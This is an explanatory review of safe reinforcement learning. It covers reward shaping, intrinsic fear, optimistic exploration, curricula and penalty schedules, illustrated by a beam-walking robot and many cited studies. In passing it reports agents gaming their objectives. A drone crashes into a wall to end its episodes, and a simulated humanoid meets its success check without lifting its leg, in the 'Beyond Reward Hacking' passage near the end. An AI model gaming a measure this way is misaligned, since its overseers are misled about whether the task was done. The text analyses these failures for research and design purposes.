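An agent without shaping whose Q-values all start higher than the shaped agent's by $\Phi(s)$ has the same difference, because its Q-values already include the two potentials. Given the same experiences, both agents make the same corrections throughout training. They also choose actions with the same probabilities, provided the choice depends only on how the Q-values in a state compare with each other.

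On the beam, the potential of the starting state raises the estimates for "step forward" and "stand still" equally, so shaping doesn't influence the robot's first choice. But its first step forward leads to a state with a potential of 20, which immediately raises the estimate for stepping forward. Without shaping, no estimate would rise until the robot reached the far end. This encouragement is temporary, because as falls accumulate, the penalties spread back to the estimates for earlier steps, and a robot that still falls too often learns that standing still is better. Shaping is meant to give the robot enough practice before that happens.

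This head start depends on how the algorithm uses estimates. If a policy-gradient method scores each action by the full return that follows it, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from that score whichever action the robot chose, so the average update does not change. A policy-gradient method benefits only if it relies on a critic that estimates returns from a few moves ahead, or if shaping happens to reduce noise in the returns.

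A good potential can speed up learning to balance as well as learning to advance. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the example of balancing a pole on a cart. If only a crash has a penalty, all other states look alike to the agent until the penalty spreads through its value estimates. A potential that drops as the pole tilts shows the agent much sooner that tilting is bad. According to the slides, a badly chosen potential can also waste exploration and slow learning, though it doesn't change the best policy.

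Even a perfect potential can fail if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) describes an experiment in a 25-by-25 grid that used the true value of each state as the potential. The best moves then had a shaped reward of zero, and all others had a negative one. When Q-values started at 0, the agent soon learned the route. When they started at 1, every untried move looked better than the best one, and when they started at −1, whichever poor move the agent tried first could look good. In both of these cases, the agent still had not learned the route after 100,000 steps.

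Discounting causes another problem in tasks with small movements. Halfway along the beam the potential is 100, and with a discount factor of 0.99 the shaping reward is positive only if the potential rises by at least 1.01, which takes about a twentieth of a step. If the robot's motors move it less than that at a time, each small advance in the second half of the beam has a slightly negative shaping reward and may look worse to the robot than an action it has never tried.

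### Progress that the robot can keep

Sometimes an engineer may want to change the break-even success rate on purpose. Suppose the robot earns 10 for each new step along the beam and keeps it even if it falls, and that a typical fall happens halfway. A crossing is then worth 110 and a fall −50, which lowers the break-even rate from 91% to 31%. The skilled robot still has a reason to be careful, because the slow, safe gait earns 108, while the quick gait, which falls in 2% of crossings, averages 106.8.

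The reward has to be for new ground only, or the robot can keep collecting it by stepping back and forth, as the bicycle did by riding in a loop. The reward also gives the robot a new place to stall, because a robot that has walked halfway has already earned 50 and can keep it by standing there. Continuing is worthwhile only if the robot completes the second half more than about 56% of the time, assuming that falls in that half happen midway through it on average. That threshold is still far easier to reach than 91%. The robot will also fall many times, because it now has a reason to attempt the beam in every episode once its success rate is just above 31%.

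### Warnings near a hazard

A warning can also be either reversible or permanent. With a potential of −2 for each degree of lean, the robot loses 10 when it leans by five degrees and gets the 10 back when it straightens up, so twenty such wobbles on the way across don't change its total reward. A fall also restores the lost reward, because the potential after a fall is zero. The cancellation requires this, and the amount is small beside the penalty for falling. A permanent penalty of 10 for each wobble would add up to 200, and standing still would then score better than crossing without a fall.

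The best-known permanent warning is the *intrinsic fear* model, designed for agents that forget their accidents and repeat them, as the one on the hill did. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, use a deep Q-network (DQN). A DQN estimates Q-values with a neural network and trains on a store of recent experience. A larger penalty does not prevent the forgetting, because the store discards the penalty along with the accident.

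The remedy is a second network, the fear network, that predicts the probability of an accident within the next few moves. After an accident, the algorithm puts the last few states of the episode in a danger store and the earlier ones in a safe store. It never deletes states from the danger store, which stays small because accidents are rare. The fear network trains on equal numbers of examples from both stores. The agent then subtracts $\lambda F(s')$ from the value of any move to a state $s'$, where $F(s')$ is the predicted probability and $\lambda$ is a weight called the fear factor.

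The *fear radius*, the number of moves before an accident that count as dangerous, strongly affected the results. On the hill, where a few moves are enough to escape, Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 5, and within 14 attempts every agent with intrinsic fear learned to avoid the drop indefinitely. On the pole-balancing task, an ordinary DQN typically had 4,000 to 5,000 accidents. Some agents with a short radius had only a few hundred, but others failed because their fear network warned them just five moves before a crash, when it was too late to recover. A radius of 20 gave earlier warnings, but at the start of training no episode lasted 20 moves, so every state counted as dangerous. The researchers therefore raised the fear factor gradually from zero over a million steps.

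The results on Atari games, where losing a life counted as an accident, were more mixed. In Seaquest, the agent with the warning scored higher but lost lives about as often. It seemed to have fewer accidents early on and then to accept more of them in exchange for a higher score. In Asteroids, it scored higher and lost fewer lives. The largest improvement was in Freeway.

Intrinsic fear can change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the original best policy spends at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of its time in dangerous states, the average reward per step drops by at most $\lambda\epsilon$, where $\lambda$ is the fear factor. With the fear factor of 40 they used on the hill, this bound is informative only if the original best policy is in danger less than 2.5% of the time, since otherwise it allows the loss of the entire reward.

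This assumption fails on the beam, because a robot in the middle of it is always a few moves from a fall. The equal mixture of examples adds to the problem, since a posture that is equally common in both stores gets a fear score of 0.5, even if the skilled robot now falls from it only once in a thousand times. With a fear factor of 10, ten moves through such postures would bring a total fear penalty of 50, and even a robot that never fell would do better by standing still. Intrinsic fear suits tasks in which the agent can work at a distance from the hazard. For other tasks, an engineer could try using the negative fear score as a potential, so that the robot regains the lost reward once it reaches safety. Lipton and colleagues did not test this version.

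### Optimistic starting values

A stalled agent underrates something it has hardly tried, which is the opposite problem from an agent that forgets accidents. One remedy is to start all Q-values too high. Every action the agent tries then turns out worse than estimated, so its estimate drops and the untried actions become the most attractive. Wiewiora notes that in deterministic tasks with a distant goal, an optimistic start allows an agent to find the goal in a time that grows polynomially with the number of states and actions, while with a pessimistic start the time can grow exponentially.

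High starting values are easy to set in a table but hard to set in a neural network, whose outputs usually start near zero. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) gets the same effect by shifting the rewards. Adding a constant $b$ to every reward changes all true values by $b/(1-\gamma)$, while the untrained network's outputs stay near zero. With a discount factor of 0.99, subtracting 0.5 from every reward lowers the true values by 50, so the untrained network's estimates are 50 higher relative to the true values than before.

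Negative rewards can therefore encourage or suppress exploration, depending on where they apply. If the beam robot loses 1 on every time step, its estimate for standing still drops below zero, and stepping onto the beam, which it has not tried, looks better. The loss of 1 per step in MountainCar encouraged exploration in the same way. If the robot loses 100 only when it falls, its estimate for stepping forward drops while the estimate for standing still stays at zero, so standing still looks better.

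Sun and colleagues applied the same reasoning to exploration bonuses. They used *random network distillation*, or RND, in which one network learns to imitate another with fixed random weights. The bonus is the imitation error, which is larger in unfamiliar states. At the start of training every state is unfamiliar, so the bonus is close to 1 everywhere. For a DQN, this amounts to shifting all rewards up, which makes the untrained network's value estimates too pessimistic. In MountainCar and a set of grid-world navigation tasks, with ten runs each, a DQN with this bonus did worse than one with no bonus. When they subtracted 1 from the bonus, so that it was never positive, the DQN did better than the one with no bonus, and subtracting 1.5 helped further.

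An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value receives a bonus only after it visits a new state, and it may never do so if its initial estimates are pessimistic. Bonuses worked without a reward shift in MysteryPath, but those experiments used PPO, which keeps sampling actions at random. Sun and colleagues found their method robust to the size of the shift, though they have no theory for choosing that size.

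They also claim that a constant shift leaves the best policy unchanged. Müller and Kudenko point out that this can fail in tasks whose episodes end, as it did when a loss of 1 per step gave the beam robot a reason to jump off. Treating the shift as a potential fixes this. With a discount factor of 0.99, a constant potential of 100 takes away 1 on each ordinary move and 100 on the move that ends the episode, so every episode's discounted total falls by 100 however long it lasts. But the robot also loses 100 when it crosses successfully, and until its estimates have settled, this can drive it away from the far end of the beam as well as from the drop.

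### Bonuses that lead into danger

An exploration bonus must be large to overcome a large penalty. With a penalty of 100, a robot with a 30% success rate needs a bonus of at least 67 per attempt to prefer the beam. At 60% it needs 34, at 80% it needs 12, and at 91% it needs none. Most bonuses fade as the robot becomes familiar with the task, regardless of its skill. If the bonus fades faster than the robot improves, the robot stalls again. If it fades more slowly, the robot keeps attempting crossings that the penalty was meant to discourage. In MysteryPath the bonus was easy to balance because the penalty for a fall was only 1/128.

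The bonus may also reward the accident itself. A robot that seldom falls is less familiar with the air beside the beam than with anything on it, so the most careful robot gets the largest bonus for falling. Sun and colleagues caution that curiosity can also trap an agent in places where the outcome is random, since randomness can look like something still to learn. A gusty section of the beam could keep attracting the robot for this reason.

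### Optimism about reward and danger

*Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) introduces ORAC, a method meant to direct exploration with separate estimates of reward and cost. ORAC builds on an earlier algorithm called WCSAC, which limits the average cost over the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%, rather than over all episodes. This average is called the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR. The stricter limit protects against rare disasters, but it also makes the agent more cautious and more likely to stall.

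ORAC trains several critics on the same experience and uses the spread of their estimates to measure the agent's uncertainty. It explores with optimistic estimates, taking the critics' average plus a multiple of the spread for reward and the average minus a multiple of the spread for cost. For example, if two critics estimate the risk of a fall after a certain move at 0.1 and 0.5, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so with a multiple of 1 ORAC explores as if the risk were 0.1. If both critics estimate 0.3, ORAC uses 0.3. The optimism therefore disappears once the critics' estimates for a dangerous move converge, which an ordinary novelty bonus does not ensure.

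At each step, ORAC nudges the current policy's action towards higher optimistic reward and lower optimistic cost. The weight on cost is the usual multiplier $\lambda$ plus the optimistic cost minus the limit. With a limit of 5, an optimistic cost of 3 lowers the weight by 2, and an optimistic cost of 9 raises it by 4. The nudge only affects how the agent collects data, and it shrinks to zero by the end of training.

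The clearest test is a maze with two routes to a goal. The short route has a cost of 2, or 20 if a hidden guard is present. The long route always has a cost of 4. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short route's average cost is 4.7, which is within the limit of 5, but its cost in the worst 5% of episodes is 20. A risk-averse agent should therefore take the long route. The agent loses 1 unit of reward on each of its first 32 steps and earns 16 at the goal.

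WCSAC often took neither route. It found the long one in six of ten runs, and in only three of ten when the guard was present 10% of the time. ORAC found it in all ten runs in the first setting and eight of ten in the second. McCarthy and colleagues suggest that WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long route and then avoided it, so the estimate never improved. ORAC's eighteen successes in twenty runs, against WCSAC's nine, are good evidence that optimism about cost can overcome this problem. Optimism needed some help, though, because agents in early experiments got stuck in a corner of the maze. The researchers placed an extra reward of 1 there to encourage them to explore the long route.

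The gains were much smaller in tasks where stalling was not the main problem. The table compares the final policies in two robot navigation tasks and in CityLearn, a simulation where the agent manages a building's energy and must prepare for power cuts. Worst-case cost is the average cost of the highest-cost episodes, with the share of episodes included shown in brackets.

| Task | Limit | Reward, WCSAC | Reward, ORAC | Worst-case cost, WCSAC | Worst-case cost, ORAC |
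|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (worst 50%) | 10 | 33.8 | 34.2 | 8.7 | 8.9 |
| PointGoal (worst 25%) | 10 | 32.1 | 32.8 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| PointButton (worst 50%) | 10 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 11.9 | 9.6 |
| PointButton (worst 25%) | 10 | 10.1 | 11.2 | 11.4 | 12.7 |
| CityLearn (worst 5%) | 720 | −1,418 | −1,299 | 700 | 703 |

McCarthy and colleagues call the reward of 11.2 in PointButton significantly higher than 10.1, but the standard deviations are above 3, so the difference could easily be chance. In CityLearn the gain in reward is more convincing, and the share of time outside the comfortable temperature range during power cuts also fell, from 70% to 65%. The navigation tasks already reward every bit of progress towards the goal, which probably kept WCSAC from stalling there.

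ORAC does not guarantee safety during training, as McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge. It is most optimistic about hazards it has not yet encountered, so it may well have an accident the first time it encounters each one. The paper's training curves come from separate evaluation runs and leave out the cost of exploratory actions, a cost that Ray and colleagues wanted researchers to count.

Optimism also corrects only mistaken estimates. In the maze, the long route was safe enough, and the agent needed only a few visits to learn that. But when a robot that is new to the beam predicts that it will fall half the time, the prediction is correct. After enough falls, the critics' estimates will converge on that figure, the optimism will vanish, and the robot will stop trying unless it has become more skilled by then.

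## Starting on easier tasks

Starting on an easier beam can help a beginner robot build skill before it stops trying. A *curriculum* is a sequence of training tasks, usually from easy to hard, that ends in the target task. If the early tasks are easy enough, attempts are worthwhile from the first episode, and the robot gets practice without any change to the penalty.

### Narrowing the beam

Suppose the target beam is 10 cm wide and the robot starts on one 40 cm wide, which it crosses 95% of the time. With a penalty of 100, an attempt on the wide beam earns 4.5 on average, so trying to cross is better than standing still. The engineer narrows the beam a little, lets the robot practise until it is back at 95%, and narrows it again. After each narrowing, the success rate has to stay above the break-even point of 90.9%, or the robot may stall.

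The size of each step depends on how skilled the robot is beforehand. At 95% success, its failure rate can rise from 5% to 9.1%, a factor of 1.8. At 98%, it can rise by a factor of 4.5. The table assumes that every centimetre taken off the beam raises the failure rate by a quarter:

| Success rate before narrowing | Average return of an attempt | Largest step that keeps attempts worthwhile | Steps from 40 cm to 10 cm |
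|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.5 | 2 cm | 15 |
| 98% | 7.8 | 6 cm | 5 |
| 99% | 8.9 | 9 cm | 4 |

Waiting for 98% instead of 95% cuts the number of stages to a third, so it saves time if each stage takes less than three times as long. Waiting for 99% removes only one more stage.

This curriculum prevents stalling but not falls. If the robot needs 500 attempts after each of fifteen narrowings and falls in 6% of them, it falls 450 times in 7,500 attempts. A limit of one fall per hundred crossings would allow 75. To stay within that limit throughout, the robot would have to reduce its failure rate to 0.8% before each one-centimetre narrowing.

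### Choosing what to make easier

The engineer could also keep the beam narrow and start the robot closer to the end, but this alone does little for a beginner. If the robot is equally likely to fall at every step, a 30% chance of crossing all ten steps means an 88.7% chance of completing each one. Even a one-step crossing would then have an average reward of about −2.5. At 98% per step, the average reward is positive if the robot starts four steps from the end, but the full beam requires just over 99% per step. A shorter crossing therefore helps once the robot has some balance, but a wider beam is better for teaching it balance.

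Starting positions also have to be feasible. If a program picks them at random near the goal, the robot may start in a posture from which it cannot recover. *Automatic Curricula via Expert Demonstrations* (2021) avoids this by taking starting positions from recordings of an expert, which also make it easier to judge how hard each position is.

Moving the goal closer has a similar effect to moving the start. *Mapless Navigation* (2021) describes a drone that had to fly to a point 4 metres away, which took at least 40 correct actions in a row. The untrained drone could not get there within the 200-step limit and learned to fly into a wall to end the episode. The researchers then set the goal at 2 metres for the first 500 episodes and at 3 and 4 metres for the next thousand, and training converged.

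Other common choices are to remove hazards or accept a less precise result, for example by counting the crossing as a success if the robot gets within half a metre of the end. Lowering the beam to just above a soft mat protects the hardware, but it does not prevent stalling if a fall still brings a penalty of 100. If the engineer also lowers the penalty, the safety rule changes along with the task.

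### When to move on

A robot can pass a promotion test by luck. If the engineer narrows the beam after 20 crossings with at most one fall, a robot with a 90% success rate passes 39% of the time, although it is already below the break-even rate. If the test is 100 crossings with at most five falls, the same robot passes only 6% of the time, while a robot with a 98% success rate almost always passes.

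Toonen and Simão (2025), in *Making Reinforcement Learning Safer via Curriculum Learning*, compared a fixed schedule with a promotion rule. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal among hazards with a cost limit of 5. They designed seven tasks by hand, each adding one difficulty from the target task, such as a hazard on the straight line to the goal. The fixed schedule moved to the next task after 10, 20, 40, 100, 300 and 700 epochs of 1,000 steps, giving the later tasks more time because they were harder. The agent left each early task before fully mastering it, partly to save time and partly because habits that suit an easy task too well may be unsafe in the next one.

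Their promotion rule counts an epoch as successful if the agent completes an episode and its expected cost is at most $\beta$ times the limit. After a set number of successful epochs, the agent moves on. On the beam, where the limit is 0.01, a $\beta$ of 5 promotes the robot at a 95% success rate. A $\beta$ of 1 would hold it back until it fell in no more than 1% of crossings. The rule never sends an agent back to an easier task, though Toonen and Simão mention an earlier method that does.

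In their first experiment, the fixed schedule ended at the fifth task. Most of the algorithms they tried had lower violation regret (the summed excess of expected cost over the limit) with this curriculum than without one, and earned about the same return. They then compared direct training, the fixed schedule and the promotion rule, using each task after the first as the target in turn. With a standard multiplier algorithm, the promotion rule had the lowest regret when the target was the fifth, sixth or seventh task, mainly because it reduced the early burst of violations. Its return was slightly lower than with direct training. On the hardest target, every version reached the goal within the cost limit in fewer than 30% of test episodes.

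With two of the four algorithms tested, many agents never met the promotion rule and so never reached the hardest task. Their regret cannot fairly be compared with the regret of agents that reached it. Toonen and Simão suggest using the promotion times of successful agents to design a better fixed schedule, which guarantees that every agent reaches the hardest task.

### Keeping old skills and testing new ones

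A network that trains on a new task can lose what it learned on the old one. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Learning for Safe Mapless Navigation*, tested a simple protection against this. They trained a simulated wheeled robot in three rooms, the first with two obstacles, the second with a U-shaped wall and the last with narrow corridors. Before the second room, they froze the first of the network's three hidden layers so that training could no longer change it, and before the last room they froze the second layer too. For comparison, they trained one robot on the same sequence without freezing and another only in the last room. All three trained for 6 million steps.

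They then tested each robot in the last room and in five new ones. With freezing, the robot averaged about ten fewer collisions per hundred episodes than with direct training, which nearly halved the number in the new rooms. Without freezing, it averaged about one more than with direct training. The researchers also used a verification program to look for situations in which the network would choose a dangerous action, such as turning left with an obstacle close on the left. The average violation rate was 6.9% with freezing, 9.4% without it and 10.4% with direct training.

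These results show that an easy start is not enough if the robot forgets what it learned, but they provide little evidence about stalling. The robot received 300 for reaching the goal and −100 for a crash, so its break-even success rate was only 25%, even without the extra reward for progress. The collision counts also come from tests after training. In a network with three hidden layers, an engineer can freeze only two before almost nothing remains to train, so a curriculum with fifteen steps would need another way to prevent forgetting. One option is to include some crossings on the wider beams in every batch.

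The robot also needs regular tests on the target task, because a good record on easy tasks can hide a lack of progress on the target. Toonen and Simão ran five test episodes on the target every ten epochs. Five episodes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, so only the trend over many tests is informative. Over 3,000 epochs, this adds up to 1,500 episodes on the hardest task. On a physical robot, those episodes may cause more damage than the training, and any violations in them belong in the total.

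### Harder levels and cautious agents

*HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks, each with three difficulty levels, built on the engine of the video game Doom. Harder levels change settings, such as the speed of moving targets, and add new elements, such as moving platforms. In one task, Remedy Rush, the agent collects items that restore health and has to avoid poisonous ones. An agent trained with a fixed penalty for cost earned a reward of 28.2 on the easiest level, with a cost of 6.75. On each of the two harder levels, it ended with a reward of 0.01 and almost no cost, which looks like stalling.

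The researchers tested a curriculum with a different algorithm, the PID version of the multiplier. One agent trained for 100 million steps on each level in turn, and another trained for 300 million steps on only the hardest level. Their main comparison of algorithms also includes agents that trained on the hardest level for 500 million steps. In Collateral Damage, the agent has to fire rockets at distant targets without harming neutral bystanders.

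| Task | Training | Steps | Final reward | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush | Hardest level only | 300 million | 6.65 | 3.89 |
| Remedy Rush | Hardest level only | 500 million | 13.51 | 5.14 |
| Remedy Rush | Curriculum | 300 million | 18.82 | 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage | Hardest level only | 300 million | 11.46 | 5.29 |
| Collateral Damage | Hardest level only | 500 million | 14.51 | 4.97 |
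| Collateral Damage | Curriculum | 300 million | 15.32 | 5.22 |

In Collateral Damage, 200 million more steps of direct training closed about four fifths of the gap, so the curriculum mostly saved time. In Remedy Rush, the extra steps closed only a little over half of the gap. The directly trained agent also had a lower cost there after 300 million steps, which fits the researchers' explanation that the curriculum prevented excessive caution. Maps of the agent's movements during training on the easiest level show that it first collected items recklessly, then restricted its movements, and finally learned to earn high rewards at low cost.

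The researchers chose these two tasks because the algorithm did much worse on the hard levels than on the easy ones, so a curriculum had more room to help than in a typical task. They also report only final costs, so their results don't show whether the curriculum reduced violations during training.

More recently, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark of simulated robots, that the benefit of a curriculum depended on both the task and the algorithm. A curriculum helped in a task for a two-legged walker and in one where a humanoid has to stay below a certain height. It also helped a robot arm with every algorithm except the PID multiplier. It did not help in Point Goal, a navigation task, possibly because navigation tasks usually reward progress as well as success.

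### When the easy goals lie in the hazard

Designing seven tasks by hand is feasible, but a program can adjust the difficulty more finely. CURROT, which Pascal Klink and colleagues introduced in 2022, treats the curriculum as a gradual move from one distribution of tasks to another. *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its main restriction, which is that the agent trains only on tasks where it already performs well enough. At each update, CURROT solves

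$$\min_{p}\; W_2(p, \mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_r(\pi, x) \ge \zeta \;\text{ for every task } x \text{ in } p, \;\text{ and }\; W_2(p, q) \le \epsilon$$

Here $p$ is the new distribution of tasks, $\mu$ is the target distribution, and $q$ is the distribution of recent tasks in which the agent succeeded. The distance $W_2$ measures how far the tasks in one distribution would have to move to match the other. $J_r(\pi, x)$ is the expected return in task $x$, $\zeta$ is the performance threshold, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of each move. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on CURROT, lowers the performance threshold over time.

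This problem does not include cost. Koprulu and colleagues show the consequence in a maze where the agent starts in the bottom left corner and the target goals are along the top. A hazard lies between them, and the safe route runs along the bottom and up the right-hand side. To simplify, suppose there is a single target goal 10 metres straight above the start. CURROT can choose a practice goal 4 metres up, inside the hazard, or one 4 metres to the right, on the safe route. The agent reaches both equally soon, so both meet the performance threshold. CURROT chooses the one in the hazard because it is 6 metres from the target, while the safe one is 10.8 metres away.

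An agent given a goal inside the hazard can either enter and violate the limit, or stay out and fail the task. The constrained algorithm trains it to stay out, but the curriculum keeps placing goals inside. In the experiments, CURROT placed most of its early goals in the hazard, and its agents committed many violations before they eventually learned the maze perfectly.

Subtracting cost from the return does not reliably fix the performance threshold, because a high return can still offset the cost. The threshold of 0.6 in these experiments suggests that the score is based on the success rate. If so, an agent that always succeeds but enters the hazard once, at a cost of 0.25, scores 0.75 and passes.

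### Two thresholds and three phases

Safe Curriculum Generation (SCG), the method that Koprulu and colleagues propose, keeps the two quantities apart. It adds a cost threshold to CURROT's problem:

$$J_c(\pi, x) \le \tilde{D} \;\text{ for every task } x \text{ in } p$$

The cost threshold $\tilde{D}$ applies to each training task, whereas the limit $d$ applies to the average over the tasks. In the experiments, $d$ was 0, but $\tilde{D}$ was 0.25 in the maze and 1 elsewhere, so the curriculum allowed tasks with a small cost while the learning algorithm still pushed the cost towards zero.

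An untrained agent may not meet both thresholds in any task, so SCG approaches them in three phases:

1. **Find safe tasks.** SCG keeps a store of successful tasks. At first, a task counts as successful if its cost is no higher than the median in the store. SCG draws new tasks near the successful ones and searches more widely around those whose cost is still high. The phase ends when the median cost is down to $\tilde{D}$.
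2. **Find tasks the agent does well.** A task now counts as successful if its return is at least the median in the store. The phase ends when the median return reaches $\zeta$.
3. **Move towards the target.** From here on, a task has to meet both thresholds, and SCG shifts the distribution towards the target as CURROT does.

On the beam, SCG might begin with very wide beams and short crossings, because the robot rarely falls there. It would then favour settings where the robot reaches the end, and finally narrow the beam and lengthen the crossing together. In the maze, SCG placed its early goals along the bottom and counted reaching a wide area around each one as success. Later it moved the goals up the safe right-hand side and required more precision. Some goals lay inside the hazard or a wall, but the agent could get close enough to succeed from outside.

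### Few violations or few attempts

Koprulu and colleagues ran SCG ten times in the maze and five times in each of two more realistic tasks. In one, a simulated car drives to a goal, and in the other it pushes a box there. They compared SCG with CURROT, four other automatic curricula, two versions of CURROT that took cost into account, and direct training on the target. All of the methods used PPO with a multiplier and trained for between 1.5 and 3 million steps.

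SCG's final policies had a median cost of zero and the highest median success rate in all three tasks. CURROT also ended with zero cost in all three but matched SCG's success only in the maze. Subtracting cost from the return worked well in the typical maze run but failed in others. Replacing CURROT's performance threshold with a cost threshold led to unreliable policies, because a task can be safe even if the agent learns little from it.

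SCG had the lowest violation regret in each task among the methods that achieved both zero cost and the highest success rate. Direct training had the lowest regret of all in the maze, but it failed to learn the task reliably. Koprulu and colleagues suggest that the agent became too conservative. If so, it avoided violations by making few real attempts. In the other two tasks, direct training had some of the highest regrets and still did not learn consistently.

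Regret during training is therefore informative only alongside the success rate on the target. This matters more with a curriculum, which can lower regret simply by delaying the hard tasks. SCG did delay them, and its policies took longer than any other method's to stop violating the limit on the maze's target goals, as opposed to its training goals. An agent deployed halfway through SCG's training would have been unsafe.

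The researchers also removed parts of SCG in the box-pushing task. Without the safety phase, regret rose slightly and several runs ended with unsafe policies. Without the performance phase, regret stayed about as low as with the full method, but the agent learned somewhat more slowly. Removing both phases gave the highest regret, the slowest learning and a lower final success rate. Having some early search for manageable tasks therefore seems to matter more than the exact form it takes, though with five runs per version the smaller differences are uncertain.

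The results were sensitive to some settings. Halving the cost threshold from 1 to 0.5 reduced regret in some runs, but the results varied much more and several final policies were unsafe. SCG can also mix the two goals in its early phases, for example by giving some weight to reward while it searches for safe tasks. Introducing this mix over 5 or 20 updates instead of 10 lowered success.

### What a curriculum requires

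A hand-made curriculum requires someone who understands the task well enough to break it into skills. An automatic one requires a few numbers that describe the difficulty, such as the position of the goal, and an environment where a program can change them. This is easy in a simulator, but on a physical beam, somebody has to build or adjust the beam for every stage. Automatic methods also need tuning. Koprulu and colleagues tried several values for some of SCG's settings, and each trial is a training run with its own violations. The regret of the final runs doesn't include those violations.

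A small change in a setting can require a large change in skill. On a beam 40 cm wide, the robot can walk with its feet side by side. At some narrower width it has to start putting one foot in front of the other, and a robot that has perfected the wide stance may fall nearly every time. Its success rate would then drop far below 0.909 when the beam narrows by a single centimetre, and more practice on the wider beam would only strengthen the wrong habit. Regular tests on beams a few centimetres narrower would reveal the problem early but cause some falls. It may be better to mark a narrow line on the wide beam and reward the robot for staying on it.

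The first task also has to be safe already, since a curriculum does not protect the robot while it learns that task. Koprulu and colleagues acknowledge that if SCG starts with unsafe tasks, it may need several rounds to find safe ones. Some tasks have no safe version because the hazard is part of them from the beginning. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, 2020) deals with this by adding an instructor that resets the agent when it behaves dangerously. The curriculum then varies the instructor's interventions instead of the tasks.

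None of these curricula guarantees a maximum number of violations. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) instead gives a probabilistic guarantee of the policy's safety. It uses sampled episodes to estimate a region of situations where the policy meets a strict bound on the probability of violations, and a larger region where it meets a looser bound. It then generates new training situations inside the larger region but outside the smaller one. On the beam, if the robot meets a 1% bound at widths above 30 cm and a 10% bound at widths above 20 cm, it would next train on widths between 20 and 30 cm.

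The guarantee assumes that every starting situation is safe and that the episodes in training are representative of those in use. It also applies only to a given policy, not to the process that produced it. Estimating a 10% failure rate requires the robot to cross the beam many times and fall in about a tenth of those crossings.

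## Tightening the safety rule during training

The beam robot can also start on the full 10 cm beam if the safety rule is lenient at first. The engineer begins with a small penalty for a fall, or a generous limit on falls, and tightens it as the robot improves. Solving the break-even condition for the penalty shows how strict the rule can be at each level of skill:

$$P < \frac{Rp}{1-p}$$

If the penalty is above this ceiling, the robot earns more by standing still than by trying to cross. With a reward of 10, the ceiling is 10 at a 50% success rate, 40 at 80%, 90 at 90% and 990 at 99%. The robot starts to prefer its slow, safe gait at a penalty just above 90, so the engineer shouldn't set the penalty that high until the robot completes more than 90% of its crossings.

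Setting the penalty at half the ceiling is safer than setting it at the ceiling, because the average return from an attempt is then half of what it would be without a penalty. At 80% success, the penalty is 20 and the average return is 4. Under this rule, the penalty passes 90 when the robot succeeds about 95% of the time.

### Raising the penalty on a timetable

The simplest schedule depends only on how long training has run. Suppose the penalty rises steadily from 0 to 100 over 10,000 episodes. The robot has to reach 50% success by episode 1,000, 80% by episode 4,000 and 90% by episode 9,000. If it needs 2,000 episodes to reach 50%, the penalty is already 20, which requires 67%. The robot may stop trying, and the penalty will keep rising even if it does.

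A robot that learns fast has a different problem. It may master the quick gait by episode 2,000, but the penalty doesn't favour the slow, safer gait until episode 9,000. At a 2% fall rate, the robot falls about 140 times in those 7,000 episodes, although it could have started learning the safer gait much earlier.

Preset schedules are nevertheless common in training legged robots, where learning can stall because the robot stands still. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), which trains walking policies for many robot bodies, raises all its penalty coefficients linearly from zero to their final values over the course of training. Most of these penalties are for rough or wasteful movement, such as high joint torques and abrupt changes of action, so a robot can avoid most of them by standing still. *Shape Your Body* (2026), on the design of robot bodies, also includes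 19 penalties and a curriculum coefficient between 0 and 1 in its reward.

The ceiling on the penalty coefficient works the same way here. Suppose a robot early in training earns 2 per second for roughly following a speed command but would lose 6 per second for jerky movements at full penalty weights. If standing still earns nothing, walking is worthwhile only while the coefficient is below a third. The coefficient can reach 1 once the robot moves smoothly enough to lose less than 2 per second at full weights.

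### Raising it with measured success

Linking the schedule to performance gives slow learners more time. *GeCCo* (2025) trains legged robots to make a sequence of contacts with the ground or with objects. A robot that completes at least ten stages in an episode moves up a level, and one that completes fewer than five moves down. Some penalties start at zero and grow with the level, so they shrink when the robot moves down.

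*Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (2025) tightens a bound on the robot's actions instead of increasing a penalty. A tight bound prevents violent movements, but it may also keep an untrained robot from finding any way to stand up. The bound therefore starts loose and tightens gradually, much as an upward force helps the robot at first and fades as it learns to hold a target height.

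These schedules need a good measure of success. Bora (2026), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, describes a simulated humanoid that had to lift one leg. The program increased the required lift whenever the error, averaged over the joints and the whole movement, was below 0.25 radians. The logged average was at most 0.07 radians, even though the lifting hip missed its target by about 1 radian (59 degrees) and the robot kept both feet on the ground. The program therefore increased the required lift seven times and never held it back. A requirement not to fall did not help, because the robot could meet it by keeping both feet down.

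On the beam, the same mistake would be to count every episode without a fall as a success. A stalled robot would then score 100%, and the schedule would raise the penalty without limit. The engineer should instead divide completed crossings by attempts, and leave the penalty unchanged when there are too few attempts to judge. Even with 90 successes in 100 attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 83% to 94%, which puts the penalty ceiling anywhere from about 47 to 170.

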